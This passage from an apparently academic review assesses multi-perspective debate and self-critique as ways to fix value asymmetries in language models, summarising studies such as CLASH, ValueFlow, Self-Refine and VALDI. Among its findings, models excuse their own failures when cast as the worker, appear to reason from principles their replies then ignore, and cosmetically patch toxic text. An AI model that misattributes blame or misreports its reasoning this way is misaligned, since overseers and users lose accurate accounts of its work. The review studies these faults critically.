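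The smaller model's improvement came entirely from the open questions, where accuracy rose from 60% to 91%. On questions that the text does settle, accuracy fell from 90% to 88% and bias rose from 0.071 to 0.088. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model saying "can't be determined" more readily. Accuracy on StereoSet, the other benchmark in the study, rose from 24% to 61%, but this doesn't rule out that explanation. Chen and colleagues adapted StereoSet so that "unknown" is always the right answer, so any method that makes a model more cautious will score well.

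The neutral persona was essential. Without it, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 89% to 78% and its bias rose to 0.075, about the same as with the plain question. A debate between two opposed identities alone did not reduce bias. The final step, in which the model answers with the personas removed, also matters. In the worked example that Chen and colleagues use to introduce the method, the young persona and the neutral observer pick the grandfather in every round, while the older persona always answers "can't be determined". The model then sides with the older persona, so in this example the final step alone overturns the majority answer.

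Less stereotyping does not necessarily mean that a model's value priorities have changed. BBQ's questions are about facts, such as who was uncomfortable with a phone, and always have a correct answer, whereas a choice between a promotion and more time with one's children has no predefined one. The personas also differ in age, sex or religion, but the method does not ensure that they have different priorities. The design lesson for Segerer's proposal is that naming several viewpoints in a prompt differs from having them answer separately and respond to each other, and that merely naming them can do harm.

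### Debates about everyday blame

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) address values more directly in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*. They took 1,000 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was at fault, choosing the posts on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then debated the cases and had to pick one of five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is too little information. The researchers instructed the models to find the correct verdict and to change their minds if necessary, but not just to reach agreement.

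In the synchronous version, two models answer at the same time, see each other's verdict and explanation, and answer again, for up to four rounds.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

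GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini. So when GPT-4.1 and another model agreed after a dispute, the other model had usually adopted GPT-4.1's verdict, though someone who saw only the final agreement might take it for a compromise. GPT-4.1 was also the most lenient model, clearing the poster of blame in 79% to 85% of first answers, against 51% to 56% for the other two.

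The turn-by-turn version, which Sachdeva and van Nuenen call round-robin, reversed this. Here the second model sees the first one's verdict before giving its own. When Claude went first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round, compared with about 40% when GPT-4.1 went first. The researchers used a regression to separate a model's tendency to repeat its own verdict from its tendency to match the others. Having given a verdict in the previous round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of giving it again by 8.3, compared with 4.4 for Claude and 2.8 for Gemini. Each other model that had already given a verdict in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing that verdict by 9.2 and Gemini's by 5.2, but Claude's by only 1.03. GPT-4.1 was thus the most strongly influenced of the three both by its own previous verdict and by verdicts it had just seen from other models. Speaking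 order has no ethical content, yet it affected which model gave way more than one would want in a procedure for balancing moral views.

The study also used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each explanation with up to five of 48 values. Personal autonomy, consent and honest communication appeared more often in GPT-4.1's explanations, while empathy and constructive dialogue appeared more often in Claude's and Gemini's. Sachdeva and van Nuenen then looked for inherited values, which a model had not used at the start but used after changing its verdict, and which its opponent had used. Claude and Gemini often inherited GPT's values of personal liberty, while GPT most often inherited empathy and understanding.

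When models came to agree on a verdict, the values in their explanations also became more similar. The researchers measured the overlap between two explanations as the number of values in both divided by the number in either. Among debates that began with a disagreement, the overlap rose by 30% to 60% when the models reached agreement, and by only 6% to 17% when they did not. A model labelled the values, and its labels are rough, since their overlap with a human judge's labels was just 0.53 on the same measure. But the pattern holds across thousands of explanations.

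This is the closest thing to direct evidence that exchanging views changes the values models express, but it has two possible explanations. The other side's values may have persuaded the model to change its verdict. Or the model may have changed its verdict because it tends to conform, then justified the new one with reasons from its opponent's explanation. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to emphasise empathy and understanding, use of that value rose by 20% to 40%, yet the course of the debates hardly changed. This suggests that the values a model cites can change considerably with little change in the behaviour they are supposed to explain. The researchers also did not test the models on fresh dilemmas afterwards, so the adopted values may not have lasted beyond the debate.

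### How values spread between agents

A more controlled experiment avoids some of this ambiguity by feeding a model other agents' answers and measuring how far it moves. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, a different project from the steering framework of the same name, used 56 values from an older questionnaire by Schwartz and wrote ten yes-or-no questions for each. An agent answers after reading five other agents' responses. The researchers push some of those responses to an extreme, with prompts optimised to make an agent fully endorse or fully reject the value. An LLM judge, a language model used to score another model's text, rates every answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the value. The researchers then fit a straight line,

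$$y = \beta \bar{x} + c$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average score of the responses the agent read and $y$ is its own score. A slope $\beta$ of 0.5 means that when the others move by two points, the agent moves by one.

The average slope was 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.56 for Qwen3-8B, 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B. Agents therefore shift one another's expressed values a lot, but how much depends on the value. In Qwen3-8B, the self-transcendence values had the lowest average slope of Schwartz's four groups, at 0.45. Social power and true friendship were among the hardest values to move, while being influential and preserving one's public image were among the easiest. If this pattern holds in other models, debate will work worst on the preference for care, which is the firmest part of the asymmetry Segerer measured and so the part where he most needs debate to work.

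Varied responses moved the agent more than near-identical ones with about the same average score, which favours a panel whose members argue in different ways. Liu and colleagues also stacked agents in layers, with each layer's five agents reading the previous layer's answers, and disturbed only the first layer. The disturbance persisted from layer to layer for a value with a slope of 0.98, but for one with a slope of 0.28 the agents were back near their usual score within the early rounds. More rounds of discussion gave the models more chances to return to their defaults.

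### Recognising a tie

Combining views fairly also requires a model to notice when the considerations are evenly matched. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 345 long dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and government. In one, a bank teller will lose her job because she mistakenly overpaid a customer by $900, and the question is whether to debit the customer's account. The debit would protect a coworker, but it would be made without the customer's consent. Each dilemma comes with 11 descriptions of a character, each giving the competing values different weight, for a total of 3,795. For each description, the model must say whether the character would find the action acceptable, answering yes, no or ambiguous.

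| Model | Character sees both sides but favours one | Character holds both equally |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 97.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 95.4% | 24.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.2% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 38.4% |
| Mistral-123B | 85.2% | 62.9% |

On evenly balanced characters, or ties, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-3.1 scored below the 33% expected from random guessing, so they were picking a side systematically. Mistral-123B, the best of the 14 models on ties, still got more than a third of them wrong. People don't find the task especially hard. Two volunteers who knew nothing of the research got 92.8% right across all question types. Models that reason at length before answering tended to do better than their predecessors on clear cases and worse on ties, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the exception. Lee and colleagues often found hedged reasoning followed by an unqualified answer. On the bank case,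 Qwen3-32B went back and forth between the coworker's job and the customer's consent, noted that the character might see the debit as a necessary evil, and then answered "no".

In some descriptions, the character changes over time. When a character went from holding one value to holding both equally, accuracy was on average 43 percentage points lower for the character's current view than for the earlier one. Lee and colleagues interpret this as difficulty in following a change of values. However, the correct answer in those cases is again "ambiguous", so much of the drop may come from the same failure to recognise a tie. GPT-5's accuracy fell by only four points when the character considered a challenge but kept the original view.

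CLASH also measures how easily a description pulls a model towards one value when it conflicts with another. Suppose that 0 stands for always siding with safety and 1 for always siding with self-esteem. A model with no character description sits at $p_0$. A description that favours safety moves it to $p_S$, and one that favours self-esteem moves it to $p_E$. Steerability is then the share of the available distance that the model covers:

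$$\text{towards safety: } \frac{p_0 - p_S}{p_0} \qquad \text{towards self-esteem: } \frac{p_E - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

Across value pairs and models, the more strongly a model preferred one value, the less steerable it tended to be towards the other. The correlation between preference and steerability was statistically reliable but weak, at -0.243. It was stronger for Qwen (-0.63) and Llama (-0.55), while the Mistral, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 models showed no significant relationship. Some models are therefore hardest to steer towards the viewpoints that most need more weight. Larger models were more steerable overall and less lopsided, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

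Putting the question in the first person, as if the model faced the dilemma, lowered accuracy compared with asking about Character A. It also made most values harder to steer towards, though steering towards safety over self-esteem worked better. For Segerer's chatbot, this suggests asking an agent what a libertarian would conclude instead of telling it that it is a libertarian.

### Exaggerated viewpoints and the pull of roles

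A panel of simulated perspectives is useful only if its members resemble the people whose views they present. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, using 1.1 million reviews, comments and check-ins by 15,571 real users of Yelp, Reddit and Foursquare. They had GPT-4o-mini simulate individual users and compared the spread of values in the simulated and real populations. As they prompted for more psychological reasoning, the simulated users became more alike and their average values moved towards the ends of the scale. The simulated spread was 7% too wide at the lowest reasoning setting, 35% too narrow at the middle setting and 41% too narrow at the highest.

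For example, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to play an IT worker with a score of 0.9 for self-direction and a lower score for hedonism. After a long day of debugging and a heavy dinner, the worker can go to the gym, eat again, go to sleep or meet friends at a bar. With hedonism at 0.5 or below, the model chose the gym almost every time in 100 trials, and at 0.6 it still did so 93% of the time. The model almost always followed the dominant value, although many self-directed people would have gone to bed.

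These simulations modelled one person at a time and did not weigh viewpoints against each other, so they don't test multi-perspective reasoning, but they do bear on the perspectives that such reasoning combines. In a panel of a caricatured libertarian and a caricatured egalitarian, the two may disagree far more than actual libertarians and egalitarians do, and the panel's conclusion will depend heavily on how the model reconciles them. As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues fine-tune a small model on real behaviour and add a separate component, also trained on human data, that picks the most fitting of several candidate actions. This brought the simulated spread to within about 1% of the real one, whereas prompting alone had made the problem worse.

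Assigning a model a role can also distort its judgement in a way unrelated to moral outlook. Psychologists have long described an actor–observer asymmetry, in which people blame circumstances for their own failures and character for other people's. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, tested six models for this asymmetry. They generated 200 records of failed tasks with deliberately unclear causes, then showed each record to the same model twice, casting the model once as the agent that had done the work and once as an outside reviewer. The model had to say whether the agent or something external was at fault.

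In records of two AI agents working together, changing the model's role flipped its judgement in 26% to 39% of cases, depending on the model. In records of an agent working for a person, the rate passed 20% for only three of the six models. Some flips would occur by chance because the cases were ambiguous, but chance would produce equal numbers in each direction. In 23 of 100 agent–agent cases, GPT-5.1 excused itself when it was the worker but blamed the agent when it was the reviewer, and it did the opposite in 3. It flipped in only 6 of the cases involving a person, mainly because it blamed the agent in 94 of them in both roles, so the low rate is not a sign of balanced judgement.

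Li and colleagues then tried to correct the bias on tasks where the cause of failure was known. A question-answering system had either failed to retrieve the evidence it needed, which is an external fault, or had the evidence and reasoned badly. Prompting a model to consider the case both as a defensive worker and as a critical reviewer gave mixed results. On financial questions, two larger models assigned blame more accurately, by two or three percentage points, but accuracy fell slightly for GLM-4.6 and for the small Qwen3-4B, which dropped from 51.2% to 50.0%. A more structured prompt, which had the model state its first reaction, argue against it from the evidence and then reconcile the two, raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy to 57.6%. Training the same model to reason in that pattern, a method called ReTAS, raised it to 71.2% and reduced how often the model excused itself and blamed others,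 from 22.7% of cases to 5.4%.

In training, the model first copied examples of the pattern written by GPT-5.1, then practised with rewards for following the format, blaming the right cause and answering the question correctly. Removing the reward for blaming the right cause tripled the remaining bias. This dependence makes ReTAS hard to transfer to moral questions. A developer can check whether a document was missing, but there is no answer key for how much liberty should count against equality. The developer could instead reward the model for reaching the same conclusion from every starting role, but the model could get that reward by ignoring the roles and always giving its default answer.

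### Who picks the viewpoints and who weighs them

In his wealth-redistribution example, Segerer picks the viewpoints himself: libertarianism, utilitarianism and egalitarianism. All three are familiar from Western academic philosophy, which makes them an odd selection for a paper concerned about Western slant. He includes neither a religious duty to give alms nor a tradition that treats support for the poor as the family's job. If the model picks the viewpoints instead, the selection depends on its defaults. Copying the neutral persona from Multi-Persona Thinking wouldn't avoid the problem. On a factual question, neutrality can mean sticking to the evidence, but on taxation an ordinary member of the public has an opinion like everyone else, and the model has to make one up.

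How to weigh the views is just as open. Suppose each view can be summed up by its support for more redistribution on a scale from 0 to 10, with the libertarian at 1, the utilitarian at 7 and the egalitarian at 9. The answer gives each view 200 words. If the conclusion is a weighted average, it equals $\sum_i w_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is a view's score and $w_i$ its weight, and the weights add up to 1. These scores and the figures below are invented for illustration.

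| Views on the panel | Weights in the conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian, utilitarian, egalitarian | One third each | 5.7 |
| Libertarian, utilitarian, egalitarian | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 7.2 |
| Libertarian, utilitarian, conservative (3) | One third each | 3.7 |

The first two rows would look the same to a reader checking for balance, because every view gets 200 words. The libertarian view gets a third of the space in both, but only a tenth of the weight in the second. If the model would have answered 7.2 without a panel, using one has left its answer unchanged but made it look impartial. Replacing one panel member changes the result more than changing the weights does, even though the third row weights every view equally.

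Explicit merging would at least show how much weight each view receives. A developer could set the weights from a survey, or have the software give each view's answer in proportion to its public support, which would serve distributional pluralism. But popularity does not make a view right, and the developer would still have to justify the selection of views.

A defender of Segerer can reply that the conclusion matters less than this suggests. A user who reads a good libertarian case and a good egalitarian one is better informed than a user who reads only a verdict, even if both users get the same verdict. The user can then decide how much weight to give each case. For example, someone who cares about status more than most people do, and who asks whether to take a demanding job, benefits from reading a well-made case for ambition, whatever the model recommends. This is a strong reply, and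 it fits Overton pluralism.

Showing the perspectives to the user changes what the remedy is for. The user corrects for the model's priorities, which stay the same, so the remedy no longer depends on Segerer's third premise, that the remedies shift a model's value priorities. The quality of each viewpoint becomes more important, because a user who reads a caricature of libertarianism may become more confident that libertarianism is wrong. A recommendation at the end could also undo the benefit if users skip to it. That is a reason to leave it out when the considerations are close, but current models are poor at telling when they are. All of these experiments scored the models' text, and none had people read it. A direct test would show users either a verdict alone or the same verdict with the competing cases, then measure whether users who saw the cases made decisions that better fit their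 own priorities. It should also ask libertarians and egalitarians whether they recognise their views in what the model wrote.

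## Asking a model to criticise its own answer

Self-reflective feedback needs no panel of viewpoints. A model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it in the light of the criticism. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave this loop its standard form, in which one model $M$ does all three jobs under different prompts:

$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}}, x), \qquad f_t = M(p_{\text{fb}}, x, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}}, x, y_0, f_0, \dots, y_t, f_t)$$

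Here $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is a draft and $f_t$ is the criticism of it. The model's weights stay fixed, but when it revises, its prompt contains every earlier draft and criticism, which makes it less likely to repeat a mistake. The loop stops when the criticism signals that the draft is good enough, or after a fixed number of rounds, which was at most four in the experiments.

The results varied greatly between tasks. GPT-4's revised dialogue replies won 75% of comparisons with its unrevised ones. Its score rose from 15% to 45% when it had to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts, but its score on maths problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. When ChatGPT criticised its own maths, its feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. When outside feedback showed the model whether its current answer was wrong, the gain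 in maths rose to more than five percentage points.

Unlike a missing word, a lopsided weighting of values is probably hard to spot in a finished answer, just as a wrong step in a plausible argument is hard to spot without redoing the argument. For example, advice to turn down a promotion can be kind, fluent and well argued, and still give the promotion too little weight for the person who asked.

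Generic feedback also helped less than specific feedback. When asked to reverse the sentiment of a review, ChatGPT scored 43 with specific feedback, 31 with generic feedback and 0 with none. A prompt such as "Consider whether your values are balanced" is very generic feedback.

### Where the criticism gets its information

*Reflexion* (2023), the method that Segerer cites, adds an outside signal and a memory. After an agent attempts a task, the environment returns a score or reports success or failure. The model turns this feedback into a short written summary, which goes into the prompt for the next attempt. Over 12 rounds of learning, success on a set of simulated household tasks rose by 22 percentage points over strong baselines. The summaries are stored only as text, so they are lost if the software deletes them, whereas Segerer's reinforcement learning would change the model's weights.

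Reflexion works because the model gets outside feedback on whether its attempt succeeded. In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of self-correction by whether the model gets such feedback. In the intrinsic kind, the model gets only an abstract instruction, such as a request not to be biased, and has to rely on its existing knowledge. In the extrinsic kind, it gets feedback from a person, a tool or another model on what is wrong with the particular answer.

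Extrinsic feedback on values has two problems. Nothing in the environment shows that a piece of career advice undervalued ambition, so somebody has to make that judgement and defend it. The model also has to use the feedback. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024), which combined tests of behaviour with an analysis of models' internal states, found that the models were neither sensitive to moral differences nor able to incorporate external feedback effectively.

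### Moral self-correction

Much of the hope that a model can correct its own moral faults comes from researchers at Anthropic. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters on the stereotype questions of BBQ. They asked each question alone, then with a request to avoid bias and stereotypes, then with that request and space to think about how to follow it. In the largest model, the request with space to think cut the bias score by 84% on questions whose text didn't give enough information to answer them. The ability to reduce bias on request appeared at about 22 billion parameters. The researchers never defined bias for the models or told them how the answers would be scored.

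In this experiment, the model receives the instruction before it answers and never sees a draft to criticise. The experiment shows that a large model can follow a moral instruction, which is a smaller achievement than finding a fault that nobody has pointed out.

The same paper also shows that results depend heavily on what the model is told to aim for. In one test the models filled in a pronoun for someone with a given occupation, and the researchers correlated the chance of a female pronoun with the share of women in that job. The correlation was about 0.5 with no instruction. It fell to 0 when they told the largest models to avoid gender stereotypes and rose to nearly 1 when they told them to match employment statistics. Ganguli and colleagues say it is unclear which result is more appropriate. In a test about admitting students to a law course, the largest model favoured white students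 over Black ones by 3% when given only the question. When it was asked to ignore race and given space to reason, it favoured Black students by 7%. The correction overshot because the instruction identified a bias but included no way to check when it was gone.

Later work soon undermined the size threshold. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes it, and Liu and colleagues (2024) found that self-correction improved the answers of Mistral 7B, a model with seven billion weights. Researchers then began to debate what self-correction changes inside a model.

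### How deep the correction goes

Each layer of a language model passes on a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Liu and colleagues looked for immorality in the hidden states of Mistral 7B. For toxic language, they trained a simple classifier on online comments and used it to define a direction among the hidden states. For stereotypes, they defined the direction using the hidden states that biased statements produce. They then measured how close the model's hidden states were to each direction, with and without self-correction instructions.

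Self-correction improved the answers but barely changed the hidden states. In the later layers, their similarity to toxicity ranged from about 1.03 at worst to 0.98 at best, on a scale from 0 to 2. On multiple-choice questions, repeated correction steadily reduced bias in the attention heads, the parts of the network that relate words to one another. In the feed-forward layers, which researchers think store much of a model's knowledge, bias rose and passed its starting level by the second round. An instruction that contained the right answer gave 100% accuracy, compared with 63% for the vaguest instruction, but still left bias in the hidden states.

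The written revisions looked shallow too. In 87% of 300 sampled cases, the model added inoffensive text and left the toxic phrase in place. One passage reported that a footballer was suspended for calling the opposing team "a bunch of cowards". In later rounds the model added that many people had found the remark insensitive and that the player had apologised, but it kept the insult. Liu and colleagues concluded that the model takes a shortcut to a better answer without recognising what was wrong with the old one. They call this the superficial hypothesis.

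The footballer is a poor example for their case. A news report can quote an insult without endorsing it, and adding true context is a reasonable way to revise such a report. The study also gives no standard for how far a hidden state must move for a correction to count as deep. The small movements clearly carried information, because the researchers could use them to predict with 88% to 98% accuracy whether one instruction would fix an answer that another had left wrong.

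In the same study, self-correction worked best when the model already ranked the right answer near the top of its options. If the same holds for advice, a model will most easily correct itself towards options it nearly chose anyway. Switching to recommend the ambitious course to a user who wants power would be one of the hard corrections.

*Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, traced the shortcuts to the examples that developers use to teach self-correction, which contain patterns of wording that a model can imitate. Models could identify immoral content in their output but struggled to find its cause, and the shortcuts interfered with training meant to improve correction and diagnosis together.

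### Why it works anyway

If self-correction is shallow, its success needs another explanation. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, offer one based on uncertainty. They treat an input $x$ as activating a concept $c$, either moral or immoral, which then shapes the answer $y$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c, x)\, p(c \mid x)$$

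Each repetition of a moral instruction makes the moral concept more likely. As its probability approaches 1, the other term in the sum becomes negligible, the model becomes less uncertain, and its answers stop changing. This fits the experiments, where performance across six tasks improved and then levelled off, typically after one round on multiple-choice questions and within about six rounds when the model rewrote toxic text.

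The researchers call the moral concept irreversible, meaning that it stays moral as long as the instructions are moral. But when they inserted immoral instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the hidden states immediately became much more toxic, whatever instructions had come before.

Convergence also doesn't show whether the final answer is right, since a one-sided answer can be stable. Lower uncertainty may even be harmful when values conflict. Models already tend to favour one value when a character holds two equally, and a loop that reduces their uncertainty could strengthen that tendency.

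*Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly how the instructions work. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. One of their tools is the steering vector, which is the average hidden state for one kind of text, such as non-toxic, minus the average for another, such as toxic. Adding the vector to a model's hidden states pushes its output towards the first kind of text without changing the prompt.

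The team gave six models, with between 2.6 and 7 billion weights, four tasks. Two asked the model to make a text less toxic or more toxic. The other two asked it to rewrite a character's action so that it observed or violated a social norm. These are the results of the first revision for Qwen2.5-7B, with automatic classifiers scoring the text from 0 to 1:

| Instruction | Score | Before | After |
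|---|---|---|---|
| Make it less toxic | Toxicity | 0.573 | 0.191 |
| Make it more toxic | Toxicity | 0.017 | 0.778 |
| Observe the norm | Morality | 0.867 | 0.989 |
| Violate the norm | Morality | 0.877 | 0.086 |

The procedure that improved the text also made it worse on request. Three further rounds of revision reduced toxicity only from 0.191 to 0.154, so nearly all of the reduction came in the first round. A critic that found faults one by one would produce a more gradual improvement.

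The researchers then calculated how each instruction had shifted the hidden states between the first response and the revision. The shifts pointed the same way as the steering vectors, even when the vectors were built from unrelated texts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers averaged the hidden states over the words of each response, and polite text produces similar hidden states whether or not the model was told to revise. There is stronger evidence from adding the shifts to models that had received no instruction to revise, which reduced toxicity more than the written instruction did in all six models.

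So the instructions probably work by steering the model. That reconciles the two sides of the dispute fairly well, since a small push in the right direction can change the output a great deal while leaving most of what the model has learned intact. But it weakens the case for self-criticism. If an instruction supplies the direction, someone has to know that direction beforehand, and the model has not found its own fault.

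### Corrections that entrench a bias

An average improvement can hide groups for which the correction failed. In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues described people by combining one term from each of twelve opposing pairs, such as tall or short and heterosexual or homosexual. They measured how pleasant the model's internal representation of the word "person" was in each description, using an axis derived from 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. They then told the model to review its understanding and make sure it was free of stereotypes.

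Reflection reduced the variation in pleasantness across descriptions by an average of 73% to 88% in the four models tested. But when Zhang and colleagues compared the two sides of each pair, the gap shrank in only 53% of cases for Llama 3.1 and 70% for Qwen2.5. In every model, some gaps grew significantly. The researchers warn that reflection can lock in particular biases while reducing bias overall.

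Some of this growth may be an artefact, because the researchers divide each gap by the standard deviation across all descriptions, which reflection itself reduces. If the variance falls by 80%, the standard deviation falls by 55%, so a gap that shrinks by 40% counts as having grown by about a third. The models' answers, which are not scaled this way, also show unequal treatment. Although the instruction helped both groups, Llama 3 8B switched to the neutral answer, that the description "cannot be evaluated", for 86.5% of heterosexual descriptions but only 48.1% of homosexual ones after reflection.

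A similar pattern could occur with values. A model asked for balance might give more weight to tradition and independence but still rank power last, and a single balance score would still improve.

### The value–action gap

These studies of moral self-correction measured toxicity, stereotypes, discrimination or obedience to social norms, and *Self-Refine* and *Reflexion* measured performance on ordinary tasks. None of them measured value priorities, but *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) did, using Schwartz's ten values. It studied the value–action gap, the difference between the values a model states and those its advice or choices express.

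Their test, VALDI, contains 4,941 requests for advice in five domains: daily life, society and policy, economy and business, education and science, and the environment. The team selected 1,194 situations from existing datasets and had GPT-4o rewrite them to bring out different concerns without naming any value. Each model then did three tasks:

1. It stated whether advice in this situation should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of the ten values.
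2. It replied to the user at once, which the researchers call fast thinking.
3. It wrote out four steps of reasoning and then replied, which they call slow thinking.

An LLM judge labelled the values in the reasoning and the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the judge agreed with human annotators at about 0.62, while two humans agreed with each other at about 0.81.

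Two of the five metrics compare the stated values with the reply. The alignment rate measures how well the labels match, giving equal importance to "encourage", "neutral" and "discourage". Alignment distance measures how far apart they are. With encouragement as 1, neutrality or absence as 0 and discouragement as −1, it is

$$\bar D = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{10} |v_k - a_k|$$

where $v_k$ is the stated label for a value and $a_k$ the label in the reply. A reply that leaves out one value the model said it should encourage scores 0.05. The other three metrics follow values from the reasoning to the reply. Survival is the share of values in the reasoning that also appear in the reply, suppression is the share that disappear, and emergence is how often a value appears in the reply without having appeared in the reasoning.

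On the full set, GPT-4o's alignment rate was 0.451 for immediate replies and 0.422 after reasoning. Random labels would score about 0.30. Its distance rose from 0.169 to 0.179, or from about 3.4 to 3.6 one-step mismatches per reply. In a sample of 500 situations, reasoning also lowered the alignment rate by about 0.04 for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, but raised it by 0.02 for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers call this pseudo-deliberation, meaning that the model appears to reason from principles but its reply does not follow them any better.

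The judge's instructions may account for some of the gap. They tell it to leave out any value it is unsure about, and to score a reply as neutral if it mainly lists options. A short reply can therefore miss several values that the model said it should encourage. Reasoning may also lead a model to present more options, which would lower its score even if the user got a fairer answer. The differences between values are harder to explain away. These are GPT-4o's figures for seven of them:

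| Value | Says advice should encourage it | Says advice should discourage it | Suppressed between reasoning and reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 85.1% | 0.0% | 45% |
| Benevolence | 82.3% | 0.3% | 49% |
| Security | 80.6% | 1.7% | 32% |
| Universalism | 58.1% | 0.1% | 49% |
| Achievement | 26.1% | 0.7% | 62% |
| Stimulation | 18.1% | 5.7% | 83% |
| Power | 0.4% | 49.0% | 83% |

GPT-4o's reasoning mentioned power in about a fifth of situations, but most of its replies in those situations left power out. Some of the mentions were presumably reasons against seeking power, so not every omission was an oversight. Still, the model can evidently identify that status or control is at stake and then give a reply that takes neither into account. Rakshit and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences favours replies that sound socially acceptable.

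Unlike the PVQ, this task concerns what to encourage in a user. In its stated values, GPT-4o encouraged power in about 20 of the 4,941 situations. It had written 309 of those situations specifically to emphasise control, reputation, influence or status, so even if all 20 were among these, it encouraged power in only about 7% of them. Llama 3.1 8B encouraged power more often, in 4% of its 500 situations. It discouraged power in 8% and was neutral in the rest.

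A gap between values and actions is therefore a different fault from an asymmetry. A model that says it would discourage ambition, and then does so in every reply, has no such gap but can still have an asymmetry.

### Auditing the reasoning or the reply

Rakshit and colleagues also built a remedy, VIVALDI, which splits self-criticism into a series of steps. An extractor labels the values in a text. An auditor compares them with the values GPT-4o itself stated and lists those that are missing, overexpressed or contradicted. A planner writes repair instructions, and a rewriter carries them out. GPT-4o writes and rewrites the advice, while versions of GPT-4.1 do the labelling and planning, so this is not strictly one model criticising itself.

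The researchers compared three places to intervene. VIVALDI-R repairs the reasoning and then generates a new reply from it. VIVALDI-D leaves reasoning aside and rewrites an immediate reply. VIVALDI-R&D repairs the reasoning and, if the resulting reply still falls short, rewrites that too. They tested each on 500 situations with a limit of one or two repair attempts:

| Method | Alignment rate, one attempt | Alignment rate, two attempts | Distance, two attempts |
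|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reply, no audit | 0.451 | | 0.168 |
| Reply after reasoning, no audit | 0.432 | | 0.175 |
| Audit of the reasoning | 0.431 | 0.444 | 0.166 |
| Audit of the reply | 0.539 | 0.577 | 0.108 |
| Audit of both | 0.533 | 0.521 | 0.145 |

By this measure, rewriting the reply helped a good deal, while repairing the reasoning did almost nothing, probably because the model can still leave out what is in its reasoning when it writes the reply. Power remained hard to recover under every method.

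The scores overstate how well auditing replies works, because the same labelling system guides the repairs and scores the result. VIVALDI-D accepts a rewrite only if this system finds that it matches the target at least as well as the old text. The researchers acknowledge the problem and had people compare replies without knowing which method had produced them. Excluding ties, people thought the audited reply showed the stated values better in 65% to 68% of comparisons when the audit had changed only the reply, 57% to 60% when it had changed only the reasoning, and 71% to 72% when it had covered both. These rates come from 60 situations and use different baselines, so they cannot rank the methods precisely, but they support the finding that auditing the reply helps more than auditing the reasoning alone.

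VIVALDI revises a model's answers to match the values the model has stated, which is a problem for Segerer's purpose because those values may themselves be asymmetric. Suppose a user wants to become head of her department and GPT-4o has stated that advice should discourage seeking power. If its first reply encourages her to seek the post for the influence it would bring, the auditor will list a contradiction and the rewriter will reverse the advice. VIVALDI would then have closed the value–action gap by enforcing the asymmetry. The same method could serve the user if it checked answers against her priorities instead, but the study did not test that.

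### Can a critic notice its own ranking?

Segerer's proposal assumes that a model can detect an imbalance it produced itself. A small example with invented numbers shows why this is difficult. Suppose an adviser scores two options on how well they serve two values, status and care for others, then picks the option with the higher weighted total.

| Option | Status | Care | Total with the model's weights (0.2 and 0.8) | Total with the user's weights (0.7 and 0.3) |
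|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the promotion | 9 | 3 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Stay in the present job | 3 | 8 | 7.0 | 4.5 |

When the model recommends staying, a critic with the same weights will repeat the calculation and approve the answer. It can catch a slip, such as a forgotten consideration or a wrong score, and that may be worth having. But the imbalance lies in the weights, and the answer is already the best one available by those weights, so more rounds of criticism will not correct the imbalance. Training a model on its own critiques would not correct it either if the critiques came from the same ranking.

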